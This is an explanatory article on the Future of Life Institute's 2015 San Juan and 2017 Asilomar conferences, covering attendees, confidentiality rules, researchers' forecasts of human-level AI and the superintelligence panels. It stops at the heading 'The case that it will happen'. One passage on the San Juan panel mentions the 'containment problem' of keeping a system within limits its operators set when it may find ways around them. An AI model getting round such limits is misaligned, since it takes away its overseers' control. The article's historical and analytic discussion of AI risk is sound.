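# Superintelligence Panels and Attendee Polls at the 2015 Puerto Rico and 2017 Asilomar AI Conferences

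## The two meetings and what was in dispute

The Future of Life Institute is a think tank that the physicist Max Tegmark and four colleagues founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm. In January 2015 it held a private conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". In January 2017 it held a larger sequel, "Beneficial AI 2017", at Asilomar in California. Both meetings brought AI researchers together with company heads, economists, lawyers and philosophers, and both gave a full day to the linked subjects of human-level AI and superintelligence. Human-level AI can do nearly every cognitive task about as well as a person. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. In *Let's Get Prepared!*, Tegmark (2015) listed among the institute's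 questions when, "if ever", machines would outcompete humans at all intellectual tasks. Several people who ran leading AI laboratories, or later would, discussed that question in front of their peers at the two meetings.

### San Juan and Asilomar

The San Juan meeting ran from the evening of Friday 2 January to lunch on Monday 5 January 2015. Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists eleven scientific organisers, including the three founders of DeepMind, a British AI company that Google had bought a year earlier. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Peter Norvig of Google and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Norvig's co-author on the standard AI textbook, were also organisers. Money and organisational help came from the institute, from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge research group that Tallinn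 had co-founded. An open letter on research priorities followed within weeks, as did a promise by Elon Musk to sponsor a $10 million grant programme on the safety and effects of AI, reported by the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford.

At Asilomar, the institute first held a workshop for its grant recipients, with talks on 4 and 5 January 2017. The conference itself opened with a reception on the evening of 5 January and closed at lunch on 8 January. Dates for Asilomar vary between accounts because the Future of Humanity Institute counted 3 to 8 January as one conference. Conn (2017), in *Beneficial AI 2017*, thanked five sponsors: Musk, Tallinn, the investor Alexander Tamas, the Open Philanthropy Project and the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines. Musk and Tallinn also sat on the main superintelligence panel. All seven members of the 2017 scientific committee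 had served in 2015. The DeepMind founders and Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London had left the committee.

Superintelligence was an awkward subject for AI researchers in 2014. Their field had been through several "AI winters", when results fell short of promises and the term "AI" became an embarrassment among academics and funders. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015) describes how researchers then gave up on building whole minds and worked on pieces such as vision and speech, leaving the larger questions to futurists whom most academics avoided. Horvitz, after his election in 2007 as president of the field's main professional association, had gathered researchers at Asilomar to consider long-term outcomes, but the mood was sceptical. Bart Selman of Cornell, a co-organiser, remembered it as "it's all academic—it's not going to happen". In October 2014 Musk said that with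 AI "we are summoning the demon" (Fortune, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like summoning the demon*, 2014), which drew more attention to the subject but did not make it more respectable. The conference organisers surrounded it with safer topics. In 2015 they put economics on the Saturday, human-level AI and superintelligence on the Sunday, and law and ethics on the Monday, and they kept that order in 2017. Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017) describes this as a strategy that let people tell their friends they had come to hear about unemployment. Tegmark told Khatchadourian that someone had advised him to put Valium in the drinks at San Juan to prevent fistfights, but that people were ready to listen to each other by the time Bostrom's session began.

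### Who attended

The Future of Life Institute published short biographies for both meetings, 77 in *The Future of AI* (2015) and 149 in *Participants & Attendees* (2017). The counts below include each person once, by main post. They are rough because some people had two posts. Francesca Rossi, for example, was on leave from the University of Padua to work at IBM in 2017, and is counted under "everyone else" for that year.

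| Main affiliation | San Juan 2015 | Asilomar 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers in AI and computer science | 20 | 35 |
| DeepMind | 4 | 10 |
| Google outside DeepMind | 7 | 8 |
| OpenAI | not yet founded | 7 |
| Facebook | 0 | 1 |
| Future of Humanity Institute and Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 10 | 12 |
| Economists, lawyers, philosophers and social scientists | 13 | 22 |
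| Everyone else (organisers, investors, other companies, government, charities) | 23 | 54 |
| Total | 77 | 149 |

DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, attended both meetings. Ilya Sutskever came to San Juan as a Google research scientist and to Asilomar as research director of OpenAI. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei of OpenAI were also at Asilomar. Facebook's only representative was Yann LeCun, its director of AI research. IBM, Apple, Baidu, Microsoft and Amazon had representatives at Asilomar but do not appear in the 2015 biographies.

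The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is a Berkeley group that studies how to align smarter-than-human systems with human interests. Its staff and those of Bostrom's institute made up about one in eight of the people with biographies at San Juan and one in twelve at Asilomar, far more than their share of the AI field. These figures exclude the hosts and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, whose three founders all spoke or sat on panels in 2017 (*CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference*, 2017). Slate Star Codex reported that many researchers at Asilomar had publicly doubted superintelligence, and that most attendees were American or European, with few contacts among Chinese or Russian researchers.

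The biographies are not complete attendance lists. The caption to the 2015 group photograph names 79 people, including seven who have no biography, such as the writer Sam Harris. Another five people have biographies but are missing from the photograph, so the two sources together give 84 names. For 2017, Conn lists Google's co-founder Larry Page among those absent from the photograph, and Page has no biography either.

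### The confidentiality rules and the surviving record

At San Juan the organisers admitted no press and applied the Chatham House Rule, under which people may use what they hear at a meeting but may not attribute it to a speaker. They also made a stricter promise not to share anyone's talks or statements without that person's permission. Reporters still wrote about the meeting afterwards. McMillan (2015) wrote in the *Wired* article *AI Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World’s Brightest Minds* that Musk had taken the stage at a "closed-door conference".

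The rule for Asilomar was called "FrieNDA", a pun on "NDA" (non-disclosure agreement). The institute posted videos and slides only with the speaker's approval. It also discouraged attendees from publishing detailed accounts of who had said what, so that people would not worry about how others might report their words.

These rules affect what readers can now check. The institute's 2015 programme has slides from 13 of the 17 speakers. The four without slides include Hassabis, who spoke on human-level AI, and Musk, who spoke on superintelligence. The programme has no links to panel recordings, so for panellists who gave no talk, including Legg and Shanahan, it gives only a name and an affiliation.

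The Asilomar record is much better, though it also has gaps. The Future of Life Institute announced the videos in its *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), and Conn's programme links recordings of the panel on human-level AI and of both panels in the superintelligence session. Legg's talk has neither slides nor a video of its own. The workshop before the conference included a panel called "Will we ever build human-level AI?" and another on whether self-improving AI would bring "fast takeoff, slow takeoff or no takeoff", but neither has a linked recording.

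There are also a few written accounts. The Oxford and Cambridge groups posted short notices, mostly about their own staff. The Future of Life Institute collected comments from attendees, one of whom wrote partly about Hollywood's influence on how people imagine AI. The fullest independent account is the Slate Star Codex post by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Siskind, who attended. He thought the conference had done very well at making everyone believe that everyone else valued safety research, in a way "not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". The same caution applies to forecasts, because applause in a room full of eminent colleagues is weak evidence of what each person privately expects.

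### The terms

Writers set different thresholds for superintelligence. In the 1960s, the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Bostrom's "practically every field" is slightly weaker. Vincent Müller and Bostrom's 2014 survey of AI researchers, quoted in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, used the lowest threshold of the three, asking about machine intelligence that greatly surpasses every human "in most professions".

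Good also gave the classic argument for an intelligence explosion, a rapid growth in ability when AI systems improve their own design. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity will design better machines than people can, and those machines will design better ones still. Good concluded that human intelligence "would be left far behind".

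The argument implies repeated improvement, but whether that becomes an explosion depends on how long each round takes. Suppose the first redesign takes a year. If each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of redesigns fits within two years, but if each takes twice as long, because the easy gains go first, ten redesigns take 1,023 years. These figures are illustrative and ignore how much each redesign gains. Much of the scepticism at Horvitz's earlier meeting was of this kind. The doubts Khatchadourian lists are whether intelligence has an upper limit, whether a system can gain it without slowly acquired experience, and whether software can rewrite itself at a fundamental level without breaking.

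Takeoff speed is the time it takes to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. An intelligence explosion would make that time short, but Bostrom has described how it could also be short without a machine redesigning itself. Researchers might work for decades to bring a machine up to the level of a mouse, then a chimpanzee, then a dull-witted person. The brains of a dull-witted person and a genius are nearly identical, so the last step might be small, and slow progress would raise no alarm until just before the end.

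A person's timeline is an estimate of when human-level AI will arrive. People usually state it as a 50% year, the year by which they think there is a 50% chance that human-level AI will exist. Someone who gives it a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2100 has a 50% year of 2045. That person thinks human-level AI is as likely to arrive by 2045 as to arrive later or never, which is different from predicting that it will arrive in 2045.

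### Four questions in one

The organisers' session titles and descriptions ran four different questions together:

- Is human-level AI possible?
- Will anyone actually build it?
- When?
- How fast would superintelligence follow?

According to its description, the Sunday morning session in 2015 covered whether and when human-level AI would happen, and whether it would come through engineering, "whole brain emulation" (copying a human brain into software) or something else. Both meetings then had a session on whether the next stage, superintelligence, was "science or fiction", which a panellist could take as a question about possibility, likelihood or speed.

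Possibility was the least disputed of the four. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and a panellist at Asilomar, had called fear of machine intelligence a "Frankenstein complex". Yet he told Khatchadourian that most computer scientists would see no reason why superintelligence shouldn't happen "in a million years", while nobody responsible would expect anything remotely like it within five to ten. He thought many of the disagreements arose because people had different time scales in mind. By that account, he and Bostrom agreed that superintelligence was possible but disagreed about when it would arrive.

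Human-level AI could be technically possible and still never be built, because a war, a ban or a lack of money could prevent it. A person's 50% year, the year by which they see a 50% chance that human-level AI will exist, doesn't show how likely they think this is. Suppose someone sees a 40% chance that nobody ever builds it. They reach 50% overall only when five-sixths of the remaining 60% has accumulated, so they will name a late year even if they think that AI, if it comes at all, will probably come much earlier. Two people with quite different beliefs can therefore give the same 50% year.

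The speed question is separate from the other three. A person can believe that human-level AI is a century away and that superintelligence would follow it within days. In their survey, Müller and Bostrom asked separately when respondents expected human-level AI and how likely they thought superintelligence was within thirty years of it.

Support for safety research also does not show when a person expects human-level AI. A month after the San Juan meeting, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) wrote in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* that most experts and surveys put human-level AI at least decades away, "and possibly even centuries". He ran the Cambridge centre that had helped pay for the meeting, and he wanted the research to start at once because he thought the field would need all of that time.

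## When human-level AI would be built, in the talks and panels

Both conferences spent a morning on how and when people would create human-level AI, but only two speakers, both in San Juan, put a date in writing. Richard Sutton, in *Creating Human-level AI*, gave it a 50% chance by 2040. Dileep George, in *Working towards human-level intelligence*, thought researchers would probably solve the fundamental problems within twenty years. At Asilomar, Ray Kurzweil apparently repeated his long-standing forecast of 2029, though the written evidence is a blogger's reaction to the video. Yann LeCun's and Yoshua Bengio's Asilomar slides listed what machines still lacked but gave no year.

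### Sutton's overview talk, 3 January 2015

Sutton, of the University of Alberta, is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. He spoke on the Saturday, a day before the main session on the subject, and began with whether human-level AI is possible. He argued that if people are biological machines, researchers will eventually work out how they function and be able to improve on the design with materials and methods that were unavailable to evolution. He put the chance that human-level AI will eventually happen at "say 90%". He said that each step towards it would make money for someone and that too many independent groups would be working on it for a ban to hold, though humanity might destroy itself first.

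On dates, Sutton wrote that no one knows, and offered an educated guess:

- 25% chance by 2030
- 50% chance by 2040
- 10% chance never

The remaining 40% falls after 2040. Leaving out his 10% for "never" hardly changes the year by which he gives a 50% chance. If human-level AI does arrive at some point, the chance that it arrives by 2040 is 50 out of 90, or 56%, and a straight line between his two dates puts the 50% point at about 2038. His figures also imply that the yearly odds rise. A 25% chance over the fifteen years to 2030 is about 1.9% a year. If human-level AI has not arrived by 2030, the chance over the next ten years is one in three, or about 4% a year. He told his audience to take the possibility into account in their career plans.

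After the dates, Sutton showed a 1998 graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec in which the computing power that $1,000 buys doubles every 18 months. At that rate, $1,000 would buy about 1,000 times as much computing power in 2030 as in 2015, and about 100,000 times as much in 2040. In his slides, Sutton does not derive his percentages from the graph, and people could have cheap computing power without knowing how to build a mind.

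Sutton's reading of the history of AI fills part of that gap. In chess, Go, language and the recognition of objects in pictures, researchers first thought that human ideas were the key, but methods that relied on large amounts of computation or data later did better. Deep Blue won at chess in 1997 through massive search, and Go programs improved from 2006 by sampling huge numbers of possible games. Statistical learning took over in language from about 1988, and deep learning, which trains many-layered networks on large data sets, did the same in vision from 2012. Sutton concluded that building in human intuitions about thought had always appealed more in the short run, but that general methods that leave the details to computation and data had succeeded more in the long run. If he was right, cheaper computing also helps with problems that seem to need human insight, and Moravec's graph is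 some evidence about when human-level AI would be built.

One of Sutton's own projections proved wrong within fourteen months. Go programs had improved steadily since about 2005, and he extended the trend to suggest that a computer would be world champion in 2025. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. By the time of the Asilomar meeting, according to Slate Star Codex, AlphaGo was much better and was playing moves that human masters had dismissed as stupid centuries earlier. The projection was about nine years too late because DeepMind had added deep learning to the search methods behind the trend. A board game is weak evidence about human-level AI, but the error shows that extrapolation can give dates that are too late as well as too early.

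Sutton thought few fundamental problems remained. In his plan, robots would generate abundant experience, and a learning program would come to understand the world entirely by predicting and controlling its own stream of sensations and movements. That required solving efficient off-policy learning, in which a program learns about one way of acting while it acts in another. He called this "a key technical problem". Researchers could then use the result to tackle planning, curiosity and the representation of situations. If they succeeded, he wrote, "we may have all the general principles we need to create human-level AI".

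### The session of 4 January 2015

Demis Hassabis was listed first for the Sunday session, but his talk is one of those without slides, so there is no public record of any date he gave.

George, a co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, defined intelligence as the ability to model the world and act on it. He pointed out that an animal can act successfully without much of a model, as dinosaurs did with walnut-sized brains. He put most AI methods of the time in the same "old brain" class, including reinforcement learning and backpropagation, the standard procedure for adjusting a neural network's connections. Such programs learn from a huge number of examples to give the desired response to each stimulus. George compared the result to a lookup table, with little capacity for imagination or planning.

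George thought that the neocortex, the outer part of a mammal's brain, showed a better way. Its design is general enough to handle sight, hearing and touch, and specific enough to learn efficiently. His evidence was his company's program for solving CAPTCHAs, the distorted-text puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, which needed fewer than 1,000 training examples. Reading distorted letters is a narrow skill, however, and his list of open research questions was much broader. It covered understanding scenes, linking senses to movement, learning concepts, language, and learning that combines hierarchy, feedback and time.

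George then asked whether researchers would solve the fundamental research problems in a given number of years:

- 5 years or fewer: "No way"
- more than 5 and up to 10 years: "Small possibility"
- more than 10 and up to 20 years: over 50%

By George's forecast, counted from his talk, the research problems are unlikely to be solved before 2025 and more likely than not to be solved by 2035. A working system could take longer. If engineers needed five more years to build one, the date would be 2040, the same as Sutton's. The two men came to similar dates despite nearly opposite views of current methods. Sutton wanted to build human-level AI on reinforcement learning, which George counted among the old-brain techniques.

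Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University gave no date for human-level AI in his slides for *Raising a Computer*. He argued that researchers would never really understand intelligence until they raised machines that learn many different things, in stages, from years of varied experience. His example was NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, a program that had been reading the web around the clock since January 2010. It started with a set of categories and about a dozen examples of each. By the time of the conference, it had collected 90 million candidate beliefs and learned rules for inferring new ones, such as that an athlete who plays for a team probably plays that team's sport. On Mitchell's view, even a machine with the right design would need years of education to match an adult, so human-level AI could arrive well after the key discovery.

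After five years of progress, the abilities NELL still lacked included, by Mitchell's list, a deep understanding of individual sentences, awareness of its own skill levels, goals, an understanding of time, a connection between words and anything besides text, and a body. He illustrated the problem of language with two sentences. In one, Mary catches a butterfly with a net, and in the other, she catches a butterfly with spots. The grammar is the same, but a reader knows that nets are for catching things and that spots belong to butterflies. Many researchers thought a computer would need huge amounts of such knowledge to understand ordinary English.

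The panel that followed included Sutton, Joscha Bach of MIT, Francesca Rossi of the University of Padua and Richard Mallah of the software company Cambridge Semantics. Panellists who had not given talks usually made brief opening remarks, so Bach, Rossi and Mallah probably each stated a position. The Future of Life Institute published no record of those remarks, or of whether anyone challenged Sutton's and George's dates.

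### Kurzweil's extrapolation

The question came up again at Asilomar on Saturday 7 January 2017, in talks by Hassabis, Kurzweil and LeCun. This time the organisers also asked which key obstacles remained. Kurzweil, an inventor and author who worked at Google, extrapolates the growth of computing power to estimate when machines should have enough of it, a method that largely avoids counting obstacles.

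By 2005 Ray Kurzweil had predicted in print that computers would reach human-level intelligence by 2029, according to the author's biography in his book *The Singularity is Nearer*. The Asilomar programme has a video of his talk but no slides. Second-hand evidence that he gave the same date in the talk comes from a blogger, danaedwards, who responded to the video in *Ray Kurzweil @ Future of Humanity Institution* by calling Kurzweil's "optimistic prediction" possible and writing that AGI could happen by 2029. This is poor evidence of what Kurzweil said, because the blogger does not quote the talk and gets the host's name wrong, but the date matches the one Kurzweil had been giving for more than a decade.

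Kurzweil explained his reasoning in other interviews and talks from the period. In *Touching the future* (Kurzweil, 2017), he said he came across exponential growth in 1981, while studying technology trends to time his own projects. His favourite illustration was the Human Genome Project. In the interview *Ray Kurzweil on Turing tests, brain extenders, and artificial intelligence ethics* (Thompson, 2017), he recalled that scientists had collected 1% of the genome after seven years, halfway through the project. At a constant pace, the whole genome would have taken 700 years. But if the total doubles every year, 1% becomes 128% after seven more years, so a project that is 1% complete after seven years is about halfway to its finish.

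Kurzweil applied the same reasoning to computers. In an oral history for the Computer History Museum (2013), he said that computers would be a billion times more powerful and 100,000 times smaller in 25 years. A billion is about thirty doublings, so this implies a doubling every ten months. With Sutton's 18-month doubling, computers would become only about 100,000 times more powerful in that time.

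That difference could account for most of the gap between their dates. The twelve years from January 2017 to January 2029 allow about fourteen doublings at Kurzweil's pace, which makes computers roughly 20,000 times more powerful. The same increase takes until 2038 at Sutton's pace, close to the year by which he gave human-level AI a 50% chance. Neither man made this comparison, and it assumes that both were measuring how much computing power a fixed sum buys. But it shows that two people could agree on how much more computing power human-level AI needs and still disagree by nine years about when it would be built.

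One weakness of the genome comparison is that nobody in 2017 could measure how much of the work toward human-level AI was done. Biologists knew roughly how long the genome was, so they could tell when they had collected 1% of it. A curve of computing power gives a date for human-level AI only if someone also knows how much computing it requires and expects the right software to exist by then. Sutton argued from the history of AI that the software tends to follow the computing, but LeCun and Bengio described abilities for which they thought researchers still lacked adequate methods.

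### The missing abilities

LeCun (2017), in *A Path to AI*, observed that nearly all the AI in use was supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that people have labeled. He thought this was insufficient for "real" AI because most human and animal learning has no labels. Babies learn about depth, gravity and the permanence of objects by watching the world. LeCun said that machines lacked the common sense that comes from this kind of learning. His example resembled Mitchell's butterfly. If a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large, "it" means the trophy, but if "it" is too small, "it" means the suitcase. Telling which is meant requires knowing how objects fit inside each other.

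He defined common sense as the ability to fill in blanks, such as the hidden part of an object, a missing word or what will happen next. A machine could practise this without labels by predicting one part of its input from another. He called this predictive, or unsupervised, learning "the missing link".

LeCun also had a numerical argument, based on how much information each kind of learning supplies:

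| Type of learning | What the machine predicts | Information per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement | An occasional reward | A few bits |
| Supervised | A label or a few numbers | 10 to 10,000 bits |
| Unsupervised | Any missing part of its input, such as the next frames of a video | Millions of bits, though unreliable ones |

LeCun quoted Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, on why learning by prediction matters. The brain has about 10<sup>14</sup> connections and a person lives for about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, so there are about 100,000 connections to set for every second of life. Rewards and labels arrive far too slowly to set that many, and only the senses supply enough data. LeCun inferred that a large learning machine would also have to get most of its knowledge by prediction.

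Because the future is uncertain, a program trained to minimise its error on the next frames of a video predicts the average of everything that might happen, which is a blur. LeCun favoured generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces candidate predictions and a second is trained to distinguish them from real data. The first thereby learns to produce a single sharp and plausible future. He called these networks "extremely promising" but said that video prediction was "far from a complete solution".

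LeCun gave no year for human-level AI on his slides. The abstract for a seminar two months earlier, in Robohub's *Yann LeCun* (2016), describes learning from unlabelled data as the challenge of "the next several years". This time scale covers work on one problem and leaves open how long the rest of the work would take.

Bengio (2017), a deep learning pioneer at the University of Montreal, had given his talk, *Creating Human-Level AI*, the day before LeCun spoke. He began with deep learning's successes, including a neural translation system that people rated clearly better than Google Translate's older method. But he headed his assessment of the field "Still Far Away". Like LeCun, he said that all the industrial successes came from supervised learning. He added that trained networks "cheat" by relying on surface regularities. For example, a network may report an animal in a picture because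 it has detected green vegetation in the background. Such a network can score well on familiar pictures but fail in a new setting.

His list of what was missing had seven items:

1. more autonomous learning, without labels
2. the discovery of underlying causes
3. reinforcement learning with a predictive model of the world, so that a machine can reason about dangerous situations it has rarely or never met
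4. enough computing power for models that can hold human-level knowledge
5. the ability to work on several time scales and connect events that are far apart
6. real understanding of language, including the common sense that it requires
7. a large store of knowledge that lets a machine learn something new from a single example

Bengio gave no year either. He agreed with LeCun about what was wrong with existing systems, but was less enthusiastic about the leading remedy, adversarial networks, although they had come out of his own laboratory. He described them as part of the current frontier, but "hard to train" and still unsatisfactory at extracting abstract ideas.

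### Hassabis and the panels of 2017

Hassabis was the only person who gave a talk in both "how and when" sessions. DeepMind's success with AlphaGo came between the two talks, so any change in his view of how many advances remained would be informative. Conn's programme has a video of him for 2017 but no slides or transcript, and without a record of his 2015 talk, there is nothing to compare the video with.

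The panel after the talks consisted of Hassabis, LeCun, Bengio, Oren Etzioni, Anca Dragan of Berkeley, Guru Banavar of IBM, Tom Gruber of Apple and Jürgen Schmidhuber of the Swiss AI Lab. It also has a video but no transcript, and the five panelists who had not given talks published no slides for the session. Etzioni's remarks to Khatchadourian about time scales date from 2015 and are not a record of what he said on the panel.

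Thomas Dietterich, Manuela Veloso, Bart Selman and Schmidhuber sat on the unrecorded workshop panel "Will we ever build human-level AI?" The next day Allan Dafoe, Anthony Aguirre and Owen Cotton-Barratt held a panel on prediction. Conn lists no video for that one either.

Slate Star Codex's account of the conference mentions a time scale only in passing. After describing what people might learn from AlphaGo about the mistakes of human Go players, the blogger wrote that "maybe" there would be twenty or thirty years to apply those lessons in other fields before AI took over those too. This was his own guess, and he did not attribute it to anyone on a panel. The organisers were vaguer, writing in the Future of Life Institute's newsletter of a major change coming "over unknown timescales".

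Some speakers said more elsewhere. In June 2017, IEEE Spectrum asked Kurzweil, Robin Hanson (an economics panellist in San Juan) and others when human-level AI would be built. The title of the resulting article, *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away*, suggests how widely their answers varied.

### From a list of problems to a date

LeCun and Bengio shared a view of current methods, but LeCun emphasised one missing link and Bengio listed seven missing items. The number of unsolved problems affects when human-level AI could be expected. Suppose that each problem has a 50% chance of being solved within ten years, that the odds stay the same from year to year, and that different groups work on all the problems at once from January 2017. A single problem would then have a 50% chance of being solved by 2027. The chance of solving all seven by 2027 would be only 1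 in 128, and it would not reach 50% until 2051. The delay would be longer if each problem took ten years and nobody could start on it until the previous one was solved.

| Unsolved problems | 50% year if researchers work on all at once | Year of completion if they must go one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2027 | 2027 |
| 3 | 2039 | 2047 |
| 5 | 2046 | 2067 |
| 7 | 2051 | 2087 |

These dates are illustrative, and no speaker gave them. The ten-year figure is arbitrary, and a faster or slower pace would shift every row. The dates show how two people can hold the same opinion of existing systems, expect the same rate of progress on each problem, and still disagree by decades.

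George's forecast fits this kind of reasoning. He had five open research questions. If researchers work on five problems at once and have a 50% chance of solving all of them within twenty years, their chance of doing so is about 1% within five years and 11% within ten. That is close to his "No way" and "Small possibility". A single problem with a 50% chance in twenty years would have a 16% chance in five, which seems too high for "No way". George did not publish a calculation, so the match may be a coincidence, but the example shows how someone can sensibly rule out success in the next five years and still expect it within twenty.

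The number of problems depends on how a speaker divides up the work. LeCun expected predictive learning to give machines models of the world, and those models to give them common sense. Bengio listed learning without labels, predictive models and common sense as three separate problems. Someone who accepts LeCun's account can merge them into one, which cuts Bengio's seven problems to five and moves the 50% year in the table from 2051 to 2046. Someone who also accepts Kurzweil's curve can cross off computing power, because on that curve it will arrive on schedule without a new idea.

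A list of missing abilities can also be too short. Mitchell used a row of dots for abilities he expected NELL to lack but had not named, and researchers often discover a problem only after they solve the one before it. Sutton's history of AI supports shortening the list, since in his four examples a general method with enough computation did better than the separate human insights that researchers had thought they needed. In 2017, neither a list of missing abilities nor a graph of computing power could show whether a general method would solve the remaining problems together or researchers would have to solve them one at a time.

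## The two panels on superintelligence

Both conferences held their superintelligence panels in the afternoon, a few hours after the sessions on human-level AI. There is almost no public record of what people said in San Juan, but there is a video of the Asilomar panel, and reporters and bloggers described how the panelists answered the moderator's opening questions. None of them seriously denied that superintelligence was possible, and nearly all expected it to happen eventually. They disagreed about how quickly it would follow human-level AI, giving answers that ranged from days to years.

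### San Juan, 4 January 2015

The San Juan session was titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" The Future of Life Institute listed Nick Bostrom, Bart Selman, Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk as speakers. The panelists were Shane Legg of DeepMind, Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist from San Diego. Vinge had popularised the term "singularity" for the point at which machines become smarter than people and the future becomes impossible to foresee.

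The organisers had asked the morning's speakers to leave some questions for this session, including whether machines would have goals. The afternoon's list of questions began "If an intelligence explosion happens, then what are likely outcomes?", so a speaker could discuss the consequences without saying whether or when an explosion would occur. The organisers also raised the "containment problem", the technical problem of keeping a system within the limits its operators set when it may be better than they are at finding ways around those limits. They also asked whether it was possible, feasible and likely that the technical problem of "Friendly AI" could be solved. This is Yudkowsky's term for AI whose goals stay good for people however capable it becomes.

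The institute published slides from Bostrom, Selman and Tallinn, but nothing from Musk or the panel discussion. The public record therefore does not show whether the San Juan panelists agreed on how likely an intelligence explosion was or how long one would take.

### The questions at Asilomar

Two years later, on Saturday 7 January 2017, the session was retitled "Superintelligence: science or fiction?" All four San Juan speakers were on the new panel. The new title made it easier to answer "science", because superintelligence, unlike an intelligence explosion, doesn't have to arrive rapidly. Someone who expects machines to take a century to pass human ability can still believe in it.

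Legg, Bostrom and Tallinn gave talks first. Max Tegmark then moderated a panel of nine: Selman, Tallinn, Bostrom, Musk, Stuart Russell, Demis Hassabis, Ray Kurzweil, the philosopher David Chalmers and the writer Sam Harris. The first three minutes of the recording were quick questions with the choices "yes", "no" and "it's complicated" (Pepping, 2017, *AI Superintelligence*). The panel then discussed timescales, how to slow things down, the risks and the benefits. A second panel, which included Dario Amodei of OpenAI and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discussed the technical research agenda.

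The fullest written account of the quick answers is Marketing AI Institute's *What Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom and Demis Hassabis Think*, a blog post for marketers. Metz (2018), in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*, described part of the same exchange for the *New York Times*. The two accounts differ on when Musk made a joke. Metz wrote that when Tegmark asked whether superintelligence was possible, everyone said yes until the microphone reached Musk, who said "No". The room laughed because everyone knew he thought it was both possible and very dangerous. According to Marketing AI Institute, all nine panelists said it was possible, and Musk joked when answering the next question, whether it would actually happen. He may have made the joke twice, and neither account treated it as his real opinion.

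Conn's programme also lists "What would we like to happen?" as a question for the panel. None of the written accounts gives each panelist's yes or no on whether they wanted superintelligence, so the last column below gives their remarks on what would make it good or bad. A dash means the accounts attribute no answer to that person.

| Panelist | Is it possible? | Will it happen? | Time from human-level AI to superintelligence | Remarks on whether it would be good |
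|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Yes | "Probably" | — | It would be "great if it went slow" |
| Chalmers | Yes | Yes | — | A world of superintelligent machines without consciousness would be a "massive failure mode" |
| Harris | Yes | Yes, unless a catastrophe prevents it | — | More intelligence could help cure diseases, but safety may take longer than people assume |
| Hassabis | Yes | Yes | Depends on the design of the first human-level AI | Developers should agree on safety procedures, even if checking takes years |
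| Kurzweil | Yes | Yes | — | Safe technology could still serve a bad political system |
| Musk | "No", as a joke | A joke | Possibly "only a matter of days" | Good if everyone has access and brains can connect to machines |
| Russell | Yes | Yes | — | — |
| Selman | Yes | Yes | "An uneven process", at different times in different areas | — |
| Tallinn | Yes | Yes | — | — |

The table omits some answers about the time from human-level AI to superintelligence because the accounts often don't name who gave them. Marketing AI Institute wrote that several panelists expected it to take a number of years and that others expected days. 33rd Square's *A Super-Powered Panel Discusses Superintelligence* (2017) described a consensus on years, "apart from Musk who plays to the crowd". Musk is the only person either account names as having answered days.

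### The case that superintelligence is possible

Tegmark gave a short version of the argument much later, in The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025). He said that intelligence is information processing, that the brain is "fundamentally a biological computer", and that people can clearly build other computers that are vastly smarter. Written out in steps, the argument is:

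1. Human intelligence comes from physical processes in the brain.
2. A machine could do the same work by other physical processes.
3. No known law of physics puts the upper limit of intelligence at the human level.
4. So a machine could be much more intelligent than any person.

The third step is the strongest. The human brain has to fit in a skull, runs on about 20 watts, and sends signals at most at about 100 metres per second, roughly three million times slower than light. Those limits come from biology, and a machine can fill a building and use as much power as a town. Suppose engineers could copy the thinking of an outstanding scientist and run it a thousand times faster. The copy would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. It would then be hard to argue that no machine could ever do better than the original scientist, though speed alone might not make the copy "much smarter" in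 Bostrom's sense, since it would have the same kinds of ideas and would still have to wait for experiments.

Marketing AI Institute described the panel's reasoning with a stronger assumption, that there is no physical limit to the growth of processing power. This is probably false, because signals can't travel faster than light and computers produce heat. The argument works without this assumption, because a limit far above the human brain would still allow superintelligence. It also works without the post's other assumption, that a machine at about the human level would quickly improve itself, because that concerns how fast superintelligence would develop.

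The second step is easier to dispute. Someone who thinks the brain depends on a process no computer can reproduce would reject it, and so would someone who thinks real intelligence requires consciousness and machines can't be conscious. On the panel, Chalmers separated intelligence from consciousness. Big Think, a website that covered the conference, quoted his worry that people could create a world full of superintelligent machines with no subjective experience, which is possible only if intelligence can exist without consciousness. On this view, a person can doubt that machines will ever have feelings and still expect them to outperform people at science.

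Chalmers made a further argument in a 2019 public conversation with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, published as *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (Brockman 2019). He argued that evolution has produced only a tiny part of the vast range of possible minds, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if the most intelligent minds were all in that part. This makes superintelligence plausible but does not show that engineers could build it. Dennett accepted that conscious AI was possible in principle but did not think people would see it. His position is consistent with a "yes" to Tegmark's first question and a "no" to the second.

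### The case that it will happen

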